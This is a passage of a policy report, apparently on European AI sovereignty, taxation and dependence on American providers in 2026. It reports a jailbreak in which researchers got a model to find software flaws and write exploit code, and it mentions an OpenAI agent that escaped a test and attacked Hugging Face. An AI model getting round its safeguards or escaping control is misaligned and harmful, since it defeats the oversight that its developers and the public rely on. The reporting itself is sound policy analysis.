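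An AI company could earn €3 billion from European subscribers and €40 million from advertising and owe nothing, because only the advertising revenue would count toward the €50 million threshold for digital turnover. If its advertising revenue grew to €60 million, it would owe €1.8 million, or about 0.06 percent of its European revenue.

That could change as AI companies try to earn money from people who don't subscribe. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Google already shows advertisements with AI-generated search answers, and would pay the tax on those as it would on older search advertisements. The EU could also widen the tax. The Commission's May paper mentions streaming and distribution services as possible additions, but not AI subscriptions.

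The tax would also apply to little of the business of the two men Klingbeil named. Advertising on Musk's X would be taxed if the group passed the thresholds, but sales of Tesla cars and satellite internet would not. Thiel's Palantir mainly sells software and would probably owe nothing. A digital tax could make Google and Meta contribute more to public budgets, but it would hardly reduce the political power of the "tech bros".

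### The German debate about an AI levy

A separate German debate about taxing AI began in earnest in October, after Wildberger set it off in an interview with the Tagesspiegel. "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said in the interview, published on 13 October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*). He wanted to use the money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example in skilled trades or nursing.

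He retreated the same day. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," he said on television, though he did not rule out a later tax. By 24 November he was calling a tax a long-term option and saying companies first had to use AI, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

An AI levy divides the CDU more than it divides the coalition. Jirmann and Hauser (2026) report in *Brauchen wir eine KI-Steuer?* that Karin Prien, the CDU minister for education and families, supports a levy, while Merz and the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, oppose it. Klingbeil wants the government to examine the proposals. As with the digital tax in May, he has kept the option open without backing a particular version.

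AI revenue would be hard to define. If a company sells office software for €20 a month and adds an AI assistant, the state would have to decide how much of the €20 to tax. Cornelißen expects this to cause endless disputes as AI spreads to almost all software. The tax would also affect Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs, which Wildberger had praised in the same interview. Experts consulted for *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) warned that the tax would hurt medium-sized companies and Germany's competitiveness without fixing the welfare system's finances.

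Those finances are a good reason for the debate, even if a tax on AI revenue is a bad answer. Social insurance contributions come to about 42 percent of gross pay up to certain income limits, split roughly equally between employers and employees. Suppose two companies each create €10 million in wages and profits. One pays €8 million in wages, which generates up to €3.36 million in contributions. The other has automated most of its work and pays €2 million in wages, which generates at most €840,000.

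Cornelißen therefore proposes a levy on wages and profits together, with higher rates for companies that make large profits with few staff. This would avoid the need to define AI, but it would also affect companies that are profitable for other reasons, such as a strong brand. Hauser, an editor at the economics magazine Surplus, also supports an AI tax if it is designed as a tax on automation. Jirmann, who works for the same tax justice group as Trautvetter, prefers international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and a tax on billionaires. In September the SPD's parliamentary group called for funding the welfare state from more kinds of income and value creation, but did not specify a tax, rate or base.

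## How dependent is Europe on American AI?

Europe depends heavily on American companies for AI, above all for cloud computing and the most capable models. Three American companies receive about 70 percent of spending on cloud services in Europe, and in 2026 no European developer could match the best American models. On 12 June, 17 days after Klingbeil's press conference, the US government showed that it could cut Europeans off from one of these models within hours. Most users regained access less than three weeks later, and other American models kept working throughout.

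### The dependence layer by layer

An AI product relies on several layers of technology. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg buys a German app that turns doctors' dictation into letters. The app might send each recording to an OpenAI model, which runs in a Microsoft data centre on chips designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan. The hospital would then depend on three American companies, even though its supplier is German.

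Most of the newest figures on these layers come from two European Commission documents of June 2026, the *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its planned cloud and AI law and *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). There is no good figure for models, so the table uses an investment figure from the European Parliament's resolution of 20 May, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026).

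| Layer | Newest figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The EU makes about 10% of the world's chips | All kinds of chip, including simple ones for cars | European Commission |
| Data centres | The EU has 20% of world capacity, the US 42% (2025) | Capacity located in each place, whoever owns it | European Commission |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European market, European providers 15% | Revenue | Synergy Research Group |
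| Models | The EU attracted 6% of world investment in AI start-ups (first half of 2024) | Money invested, not the quality or use of models | European Parliament |
| Applications | Over 80% of the EU's digital technology comes from outside the EU | Products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, including from Asia | European Commission |

The 10 percent figure for chips understates Europe's dependence in AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. But Europe has some leverage, because TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

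The Commission estimates that the EU had 12.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. Building more data centres would not automatically make Europe more independent, because much of the new space goes to American companies. By 2028, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are expected to account for 65 percent of European demand.

European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29 to 15 percent. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each. The Commission attributes the American lead partly to early government contracts, such as the $600 million contract the CIA gave Amazon in 2013. American providers also offer nearly everything a customer needs in one place, while customers who want to buy European usually have to combine several suppliers.

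Wildberger's 2025 claim that American hyperscalers hold over 75 percent of European cloud data is plausible but unproven, since nobody seems to have measured where the data is. The nearest figure is Synergy's 70 percent, which is their share of revenue. Shares of revenue and data can differ a lot, because a company that trains a model on a small dataset may pay far more than one that stores a huge archive. Smaller American companies such as Oracle also sell cloud services in Europe, so the total American share of revenue is probably above 70 percent, and Wildberger's figure is roughly right as a description of the market.

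### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. This restricted release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers got similar tools. Mythos initially went mainly to American companies, banks and government agencies, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute was also allowed to test it, but no EU authority was.

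This was a sensible precaution, but it left Europe in a weak position. An American company had decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack, and it had no obligation to consult anyone in Europe. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model in a letter from its representative George Osborne, a former British finance minister, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

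The Parliament debated the problem on 19 May. Speakers from most of the political groups warned about depending on foreign companies, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reported, but they wanted different things:

- **Access to Mythos.** Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted the EU to use its market power to get the model "at any cost and as quickly as possible".
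- **European models.** The Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei called for "equivalent firepower". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wanted a European "AI defence shield" built with technology such as Mistral's.
- **Better basic security.** Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, from the right-wing Patriots for Europe, wanted to spend the money on protecting infrastructure, security tests and practical exercises.
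- **Fairer terms.** Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wanted to do business with American technology companies only on the basis of reciprocity.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, said Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems. If he was right, Europe could hardly have built a frontier model in time, so access and better security were the only realistic answers in the short term.

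Commissioner Virkkunen replied that existing laws, including the AI Act, already provided the legal tools to deal with such risks, though Europe also had to strengthen its own capabilities. But the AI Act mainly helps with models that companies offer in Europe. It cannot force a company to sell a model there or share it with European defenders.

Ten days after the debate, Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure. They were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems.

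### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive, a government order that restricts the supply of a technology to foreigners. It had to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Earlier controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026).

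The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its best publicly available model until that week.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

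Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if every such finding led to a recall. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws.

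Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But if older models could do the same work, blocking Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had been fighting the Trump administration since February over military uses of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Either way, Europeans lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

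On 26 May Klingbeil had warned about the power of technology bosses, but it was the US government that cut Europe off, against the wishes of the company concerned. A digital tax or stricter rules for American companies would not have prevented this.

### Europe's response and the return of access

Two days after the order, Commission spokesman Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and called the case "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

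Britain, a US ally, asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission also held talks with the White House. The same article lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access to Mythos, but ENISA had not yet received it.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

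Fable 5 also came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick information about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no comparable promises to European governments in that statement. Programmers in Europe got a somewhat more restricted product because of negotiations between an American company and the US government.

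ENISA had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5. It was then testing the model for defensive use only and did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and was also given GPT-6 Astra. Competition between American companies can therefore protect Europe if one of them refuses to cooperate, but it would not help against an order that covered all of them.

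The shutdown was a mild test of Europe's dependence. Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses can have relied on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. A longer ban would have hurt more, because competitors with access would have kept improving their products. A ban that also covered older models or American cloud services would have been a different kind of emergency, because it would have cut off services that businesses already relied on.

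### Chinese models as a fallback

Europeans can also use Chinese models. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run the model in a European data centre. No government can switch off a copy remotely, but a later ban could stop users from getting new versions.

In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz judged that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 was about five to six months behind Fable and Mythos in June. This was one experienced user's estimate, based mostly on programming. He thought he could do most of his work with GLM 5.2, but that it would need more guidance and checking.

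A six-month delay is a nuisance for a company that summarises contracts or answers customers' emails, but it can be decisive in cybersecurity. An attacker needs to find only one hole, while a defender has to close as many as possible, preferably before attackers get a similar tool. Barczentewicz expected that downloadable models might find the same flaws as Mythos before the end of 2026. On that estimate, organisations that got Mythos in April had about eight months to prepare, and ENISA had less than four.

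ENISA's delay probably did less damage than you would expect from these numbers. When Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw found with Mythos, European customers get the update too. The delay matters more for software that only Europeans use, such as the systems of a German health insurer or a local power grid.

Chinese models also carry risks, because their developers must follow Chinese censorship rules and users cannot easily check a model for hidden weaknesses. Running the models in Europe protects the data from China but still requires chips, which are mostly American designs. The models are a useful reserve for routine work, but a ministry would have good reasons not to trust them with its most sensitive tasks.

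### Three different risks

People use "dependence" to describe at least three problems: being cut off, being overcharged and being subject to another country's laws. A country can have any one of these problems without the others.

A cutoff would do the most damage in cloud services. Nine in ten German companies use them, and 65 percent say their business would come to a standstill without them, according to Bitkom. A general cutoff is unlikely because it would cost American companies a large part of their foreign revenue, but targeted ones are more plausible. AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* (2026) gives American sanctions against judges of the International Criminal Court as another example of the danger. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, said American companies had closed his accounts.

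Cloud providers can overcharge even without a political crisis, because customers who want to leave often face fees for moving their data out, file formats that work with only one provider, and long contracts. Suppose a company pays Amazon €1 million a year and a European rival offers the same service for €900,000. If moving costs €300,000, the company needs three years to recover the money, so it may stay even though the rival is cheaper. Amazon can then charge about 10 percent more than the rival without losing the customer.

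The EU's Data Act bans switching fees from January 2027, but a company that switches providers will still have to rewrite software and retrain staff. How much Europeans overpay today is unclear. The Commission reports that asking prices for small leases in shared European data centres have risen by 51 percent since 2022, but it attributes this to a shortage of space. Many customers chose American providers because they offered more.

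The legal risk exists even when the service works and the price is fair. The CLOUD Act of 2018 can oblige American providers to give US authorities customer data that they store abroad, as a Bundestag document notes. Keeping a German company's personnel files with Amazon in Frankfurt does not by itself put them beyond the reach of American law. EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, also sees American dominance of the cloud as a risk to the confidentiality of European data.

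Encryption helps if only the customer has the key, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. It helps less with AI, because a model generally has to process text in readable form to summarise or translate it. A company that sends confidential documents to an American model is therefore more exposed to American law than one that only stores encrypted files in an American cloud.

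## What would European AI autonomy take?

Europe cannot become fully autonomous in AI this decade, mainly because it does not make the chips that train and run advanced models. AI autonomy means being able to use and develop advanced AI without needing permission from a foreign company or government. Europe could become partly autonomous by running good models in its own data centres and keeping at least one developer fairly close to the frontier, but that would cost billions of euros every year. It has a promising developer, the French company Mistral AI, and since June 2026 it has had a package of proposed laws, but it still lacks most of the money.

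### What did Wildberger ask for?

Before he called for a European frontier model, Wildberger opened a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025 by wishing for a Europe that "wants to build, not just buy". In *Eröffnungsrede beim Gipfel zur Europäischen Digitalen Souveränität*, Wildberger (2025) warned against a "me-too strategy" and spoke mainly about applications, computing capacity and simpler rules. He wanted the state to become an "anchor customer", whose steady orders help a young supplier grow. He also said sovereignty was "not about closing doors" to foreign technology companies.

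In March 2026 Klingbeil told the weekly Die Zeit that Europe should be an equal partner of the United States and earn more of the money made with AI, according to osna.fm's *Germany Seeks AI Independence, Calls for Stronger European Role*. He also said in the interview that he sometimes talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude for up to two hours a day, and a European competitor would have to win over customers like him.

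By early June, Klingbeil wanted a European frontier model. According to osna.fm, he told Handelsblatt that he would treat any state help with computing power as a matter of national security, but he mostly appealed to companies to invest and accept the risks. He was also open to starting with something smaller than an AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a planned computing centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. A smaller centre could run existing models or train specialised ones, but it could hardly produce a frontier model, because American developers are building sites several times larger than a gigafactory.

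Wildberger's tone became more urgent in July, after the OpenAI agent's escape and its attack on Hugging Face. In a Reuters interview of 30 July, he called this "very alarming" and said it was "five minutes to midnight" for Europe to become self-sufficient (carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach*, 2026).

The incident supports only part of his argument. It showed that a developer can lose control of an agent, but a European agent could escape from a test in Paris just as easily, although European authorities could more easily inspect a European developer. The American order of 12 June, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, was much better evidence for self-sufficiency. Wildberger also warned that Europeans could lose access at short notice.

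He did not want Europe to slow down. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, a spokesman for Wildberger said the ministry did not consider a halt in Europe feasible, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). A halt would go further than the slowdown Amodei had asked for.

In November Wildberger was still saying that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Digitalminister Wildberger* (2026)) and that this was possible (*Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026)). In a DPA interview published on 1 December, he said Europe did not have to choose between its own key technologies and partnership with the United States (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitalminister im Interview*).

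Klingbeil's goal became more ambitious within a year, and security became a main reason for it, alongside economic growth. He still preferred private investment and open markets. He has not said publicly what a frontier model would cost or which companies should build it.

### The five requirements

#### Chips and computing centres

Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 80 percent, according to Alex Petropoulos, who co-wrote the scenario *Europe 2031*, in WIRED Greece's *Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος* (2026). In September, a group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed a target of 15 percent by 2030, Stanciuc reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

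Tripling Europe's share would take more than tripling its capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If global capacity quadruples by 2030, Europe would have to multiply its own by twelve.

Europe would also have to buy nearly all the chips abroad. Assuming an advanced chip costs €35,000, the 100,000 chips for one gigafactory would cost €3.5 billion, most of which would probably go to Nvidia. The US government could stop further deliveries, but chips that Europe already owned would keep working, so a computing centre in Europe offers more protection than a subscription to an American model.

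#### Electricity

Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic advisers and belongs to the same group, says Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030. If data centres drew all of that additional power year-round, it would come to about 390 terawatt-hours, or roughly 15 percent of the electricity the EU uses now.

High electricity prices are a fairly small obstacle. Suppose a gigafactory needs 150 megawatts, costs €4 billion and lasts five years. It would cost €800 million a year before electricity. Power would add about €131 million a year at €100 per megawatt-hour, or €79 million at an American price of €60. The difference is about 6 percent of the total cost, which supports Wildberger's remark in July that German energy prices are not prohibitive. Getting permits and a grid connection quickly is probably the bigger problem.

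#### Capital

Schnitzer estimates that those 45 gigawatts would require about €1.3 trillion in investment, or €29 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is €325 billion a year, nearly 2 percent of the EU's economic output. She says European companies can't raise this alone and wants the EU to attract more foreign investment. That could weaken the case for autonomy, because an American company that pays for a data centre in Germany will usually control it.

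The EU's own plans are much smaller. The sums in the Commission's June package are mostly "mobilisation targets", according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission hopes some public money will persuade private investors to provide the rest.

| Plan | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, as planned in early 2026 | About $650 billion (roughly €550 billion) | 2026 |
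| Europe's need according to Schnitzer | €1.3 trillion | By 2030 |
| EU target for data centres | €200 billion | By 2036 |
| EU target for chips | €120 billion | Not specified |
| EU target for cloud, AI and gigafactories | €100 billion | Not specified |
| Original EU fund for gigafactories | €20 billion | Announced in 2025 |
| Mistral's funding round | €1.7 billion | September 2025 |

The EU's target for data centres works out at about €20 billion a year. The four American companies planned to invest more than 25 times as much in 2026, though some of that goes to Europe and some to things other than AI.

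Training a single model costs far less. Developers rarely publish the price, but outside estimates for Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025, were around half a billion dollars. Newer models have probably cost more. Roughly, running 100,000 chips for four months at €2.50 per chip per hour costs €720 million. Mistral's €1.7 billion would pay for two such runs and leave little for salaries, experiments or serving customers. A group of European governments could easily afford one run, but paying for a new one every few months, along with the many experiments that come before it, would be difficult.

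#### Researchers

Europe trains excellent AI researchers but loses many of them to American employers. Some return to European companies, as Mistral's three French founders did after working for Google DeepMind and Meta.

Salaries are a smaller expense than chips. A developer that employed 1,000 researchers and engineers at an average cost of €500,000 would spend €500 million a year, less than the cost of the training run above. A few famous researchers have received offers worth many times that average, and no public employer in Europe could match them. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of computing power can drive them away even if the pay is good.

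#### Paying customers

Wildberger wants a European model to pay for itself, which it can only do if enough people buy it. If its developer needed €10 billion a year and charged €20 a month, it would need about 42 million subscribers, or almost one in ten people in the EU.

Businesses are a more promising source of revenue. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says European companies pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral-Chef*). About 4 percent of that would cover the €10 billion, but customers would have to believe that the European product was good enough.

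### What does Europe already have?

Mistral is the only European company widely seen as a competitor to the large American language model developers. According to Kaufmann (2026) in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, its September 2025 funding round valued it at nearly €12 billion, and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML owns about 11 percent. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold in the coming year and needs more capital to do so.

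On 6 October 2026 Mistral presented a new model, Mistral Large 4, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Cornelißen noted that by 26 October it had neither published them nor named a licence. A short delay is not serious, but it shows that European customers depend on Mistral's decisions too, even if both are subject to the same EU laws.

Germany has several respected AI companies, but they mostly make narrower products. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) named five to Kaufmann. Black Forest Labs develops image models and Neura Robotics builds robots. Langdock and Codesphere sell software platforms to businesses. Aleph Alpha once hoped to compete with OpenAI but shifted in 2024 to tools for companies and public authorities.

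DFKI and Inria, the French public institute for computer science, agreed to create a Franco-German AI centre. As of June, they planned to open offices from July and start work by the fourth quarter. The centre could help researchers in the two countries cooperate, but a research centre cannot replace a company that trains, sells and maintains a frontier model.

Progress on the gigafactories has been slow. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them in February 2025, and companies and countries had submitted 76 proposals by June. A year later, Germany was still debating whether to build one. Tim Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, said his company might not need a gigafactory but Germany certainly did.

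### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The European Commission presented a package to address these shortages on 3 June 2026, eight days after Klingbeil's press conference. It consists of a proposed law on cloud and AI, a proposed law on chips, an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for using AI in the energy system, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

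#### The cloud and AI law

The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling the 2025 capacity of 12.4 gigawatts would add about 25 gigawatts by the early 2030s, far fewer than the 45 that Schnitzer wants by 2030.

Each member state would have to designate at least one "acceleration area" within six months of the law taking effect. Authorities there would have at most 12 months to decide on data centre permits, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. This is useful because it costs little and deals with a real cause of delay, but data centres would still need power stations and customers.

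The law would also support joint research on frontier AI, industrial AI and robots, let public authorities share spare computing capacity, and change how they buy cloud services. It contains very little new money. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts the cost to the EU budget at €34.6 million for 2028 to 2034, mostly for staff and administration. Any large subsidies would have to come from other EU programmes, whose budgets the governments are still negotiating.

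The law was still at an early stage in November, and the European Parliament and EU governments had yet to agree on a text. Members of the European Parliament supported the law's aim of more European control over essential technology (Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026)). Several European organisations back the proposal, while those that call it discriminatory are mostly non-European, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

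#### The chips law and open source

The second proposed law, the Chips Act 2.0, is meant to increase production of and demand for advanced chips (European Commission's *Strengthening Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026)). It would speed up permits for chip projects, deepen cooperation with partner countries and introduce a "quality label" for semiconductor regions, according to w.media's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package to boost chips, AI, cloud and open source capabilities* (2026). It also needs approval from Parliament and the Council.

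The first Chips Act set a goal in 2023 of producing 20 percent of the world's chips in Europe by 2030, but the EU's auditors concluded in 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach it. That year Intel also abandoned a planned factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised about €10 billion. Even a successful new law would probably not give Europe its own supply of advanced AI chips before the 2030s.

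The open-source strategy promotes software that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The Commission hopes to mobilise €2 billion for it over seven years. It can start on much of the strategy without a new law, but the cloud and AI law would also require public authorities to use and promote open-source components. If an open-source supplier stops work or raises its prices, another company can take over the code. This helps with databases and office software, but does little about the shortage of chips.

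### How would public authorities favour European suppliers?

Under the proposed law, public authorities would favour European suppliers. They could buy cloud services for sensitive tasks only from providers with enough protection against foreign interference. When buying innovative cloud services and AI systems, they would give extra points to bids that strengthen Europe's industry.

The first rule relies on four levels of protection. Every two years, governments would assess which public tasks need which level:

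| Level | Main requirement | Can American providers qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | Stricter conditions and an outside audit | Yes, with suitable arrangements |
| 3 | Generally no control from outside the EU | Difficult, unless the Commission recognises the provider's country |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain and no foreign interference | Practically no |

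Commissioner Virkkunen said that the US CLOUD Act makes it hard for American companies to reach level 3, and that most public services would need only level 1 or 2. An authority could ignore its required level if no suitable provider made an offer or if the cost was disproportionate. The proposal doesn't define "disproportionate", so competitors will probably challenge such decisions, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

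The second rule would give bids up to 15 of 120 points for "European added value", such as using software or hardware from the EU. Suppose a city wants an AI system that sorts letters from residents. An American company gets 90 of the 105 points for price and quality and 3 for European added value, a total of 93. A European rival gets 80 and 14, so it wins with 94. If its product were slightly worse and got 78, it would lose by a point, so the bonus can change the result only when the bids are otherwise close.

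Governments would also have to aim for at least a quarter of their spending on cloud services and AI systems to go to innovative small and medium-sized companies. That target could help start-ups more than the bonus does, although it wouldn't oblige any particular authority to choose a start-up.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think the rules are too weak. They expect the rules to preserve the status quo, because about 70 percent of public-sector activities would fall under level 1. They also object that the sovereignty assessment leaves out hardware, so a provider could qualify for a high level while depending entirely on Nvidia's chips.

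The levels would move little money away from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But if stricter rules forced a city to buy a European service that was 30 percent more expensive, it would have less money for schools or buses. It seems reasonable to demand strong protection for police files and hospital systems first, and to extend it once European providers have grown.

### Four rival strategies

European politicians and companies disagree about how to use limited money and chips. Europe could combine several of the following strategies, but would struggle to pursue all of them on a large scale.

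#### Build a frontier model

Mensch argued for a European frontier model in an October essay called "Build or surrender". He said Europe had already made the mistake of building internet applications and leaving the platforms to others. Whoever owns an AI model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it, and every company that has built a product on it must accept the change. Jarek Kutylowski, the head of the German translation company DeepL, largely agrees. He pointed out that software companies increasingly spend money on AI models instead of salaries, and that this money goes to the United States.

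Mensch would benefit from this strategy, but his argument is sound. The best objection is that Europe could spend tens of billions of euros and still get a model that few people choose. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier developer unrealistic. His business relies on models it buys from others, so he isn't neutral either.

Kuhn argues that Mistral doesn't need to overtake the Americans soon, because some customers care more about control over their data and infrastructure. A slightly weaker model could therefore be worthwhile for a ministry or a hospital. The argument is less convincing for cyber defence, where attackers may have the best model.

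#### Specialise in industrial AI

Europe could instead concentrate on AI for factories, energy and medicine, where its companies have valuable data and long experience. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leans towards using AI rather than building frontier models, according to a heise report cited by Cornelißen. Bitkom's chief executive, Rohleder, says German companies are already developing models for machine data and tables. Such models usually need much less computing power than frontier models, and European manufacturers are natural customers.

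In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron wants Europe to aim for the most useful models instead of the most powerful ones. He argues that a superpower that used AI as a weapon of domination would bring down the world order it depends on.

This strategy is vulnerable because many applications still rely on somebody else's general model. Suppose a European company sells software for €100, pays €30 to an American model provider and has €60 of other costs. If the provider raises its price by a third, the company's €10 profit disappears. Caudron's argument about superpowers is little reassurance, because the American order in June cut off customers without causing the world order to collapse.

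#### Rely on downloadable models

A cheaper option is to run downloadable models in European data centres, where nobody abroad can switch them off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and small models run on ordinary computers. Governments can also inspect and adapt downloadable models.

Mensch objects that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." The developer decides whether to publish the next version and under which licence. Cornelißen notes that the licences of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, already contain conditions that their makers can change for later versions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, Europe would have to rely on ageing copies of earlier models or on Mistral.

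Companies can reduce this risk by writing their software to work with several models, testing it with each and choosing a replacement in advance. This costs much less than training a model and would also have helped in June. But switching only works if another provider still offers a good model.

#### Hold something the United States needs

Europe could also accept its dependence and make sure that the United States depends on it in return. Its strongest lever is ASML, because American AI companies need Nvidia's chips and TSMC can't make them without ASML's machines. The Dutch government could respond to another American cutoff by refusing export licences for new machines or spare parts, and that possibility might make Washington more careful.

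This strategy comes closest to the equal partnership that Wildberger described in March, although he did not propose using ASML this way. It also requires much less new money than building a frontier model, provided Europe keeps investing in ASML's lead.

The threat may not be very credible, however. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources developed and built in California, so Washington could retaliate by blocking the export of those parts. Machines already in Taiwan would keep running for a while, so a Dutch export ban could take months to hurt American AI companies, whereas the United States cut Europeans off from an AI model within hours. If the machines in Taiwan stopped for long, Europe would be deprived of chips too.

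## Did Germany and the EU follow the call?

Germany and the EU followed only part of Klingbeil's call. The European Commission became tougher with American AI developers, but it used powers that the EU had adopted two years before he spoke. The German government set up an AI supervisor in July 2026, almost a year late, and otherwise mostly pushed for lighter rules. Much of that push is compatible with Klingbeil's call, because Chancellor Merz mainly wanted relief for industry, while Klingbeil was talking about American technology bosses. The push conflicts with his call most clearly on data protection, where the government wants to loosen rules that also bind the largest American companies.

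### Merz and the "straitjacket"

On 19 April 2026, five weeks before Klingbeil's press conference, Chancellor Merz promised at the Hannover industrial fair to ease the EU's regulatory burden on AI. He wanted "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straitjacket" (Rinke and Burger, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, 2026), though his German word, "Korsett" (corset), is slightly milder. He argued that industrial AI needs more freedom than consumer AI if it is to raise productivity.

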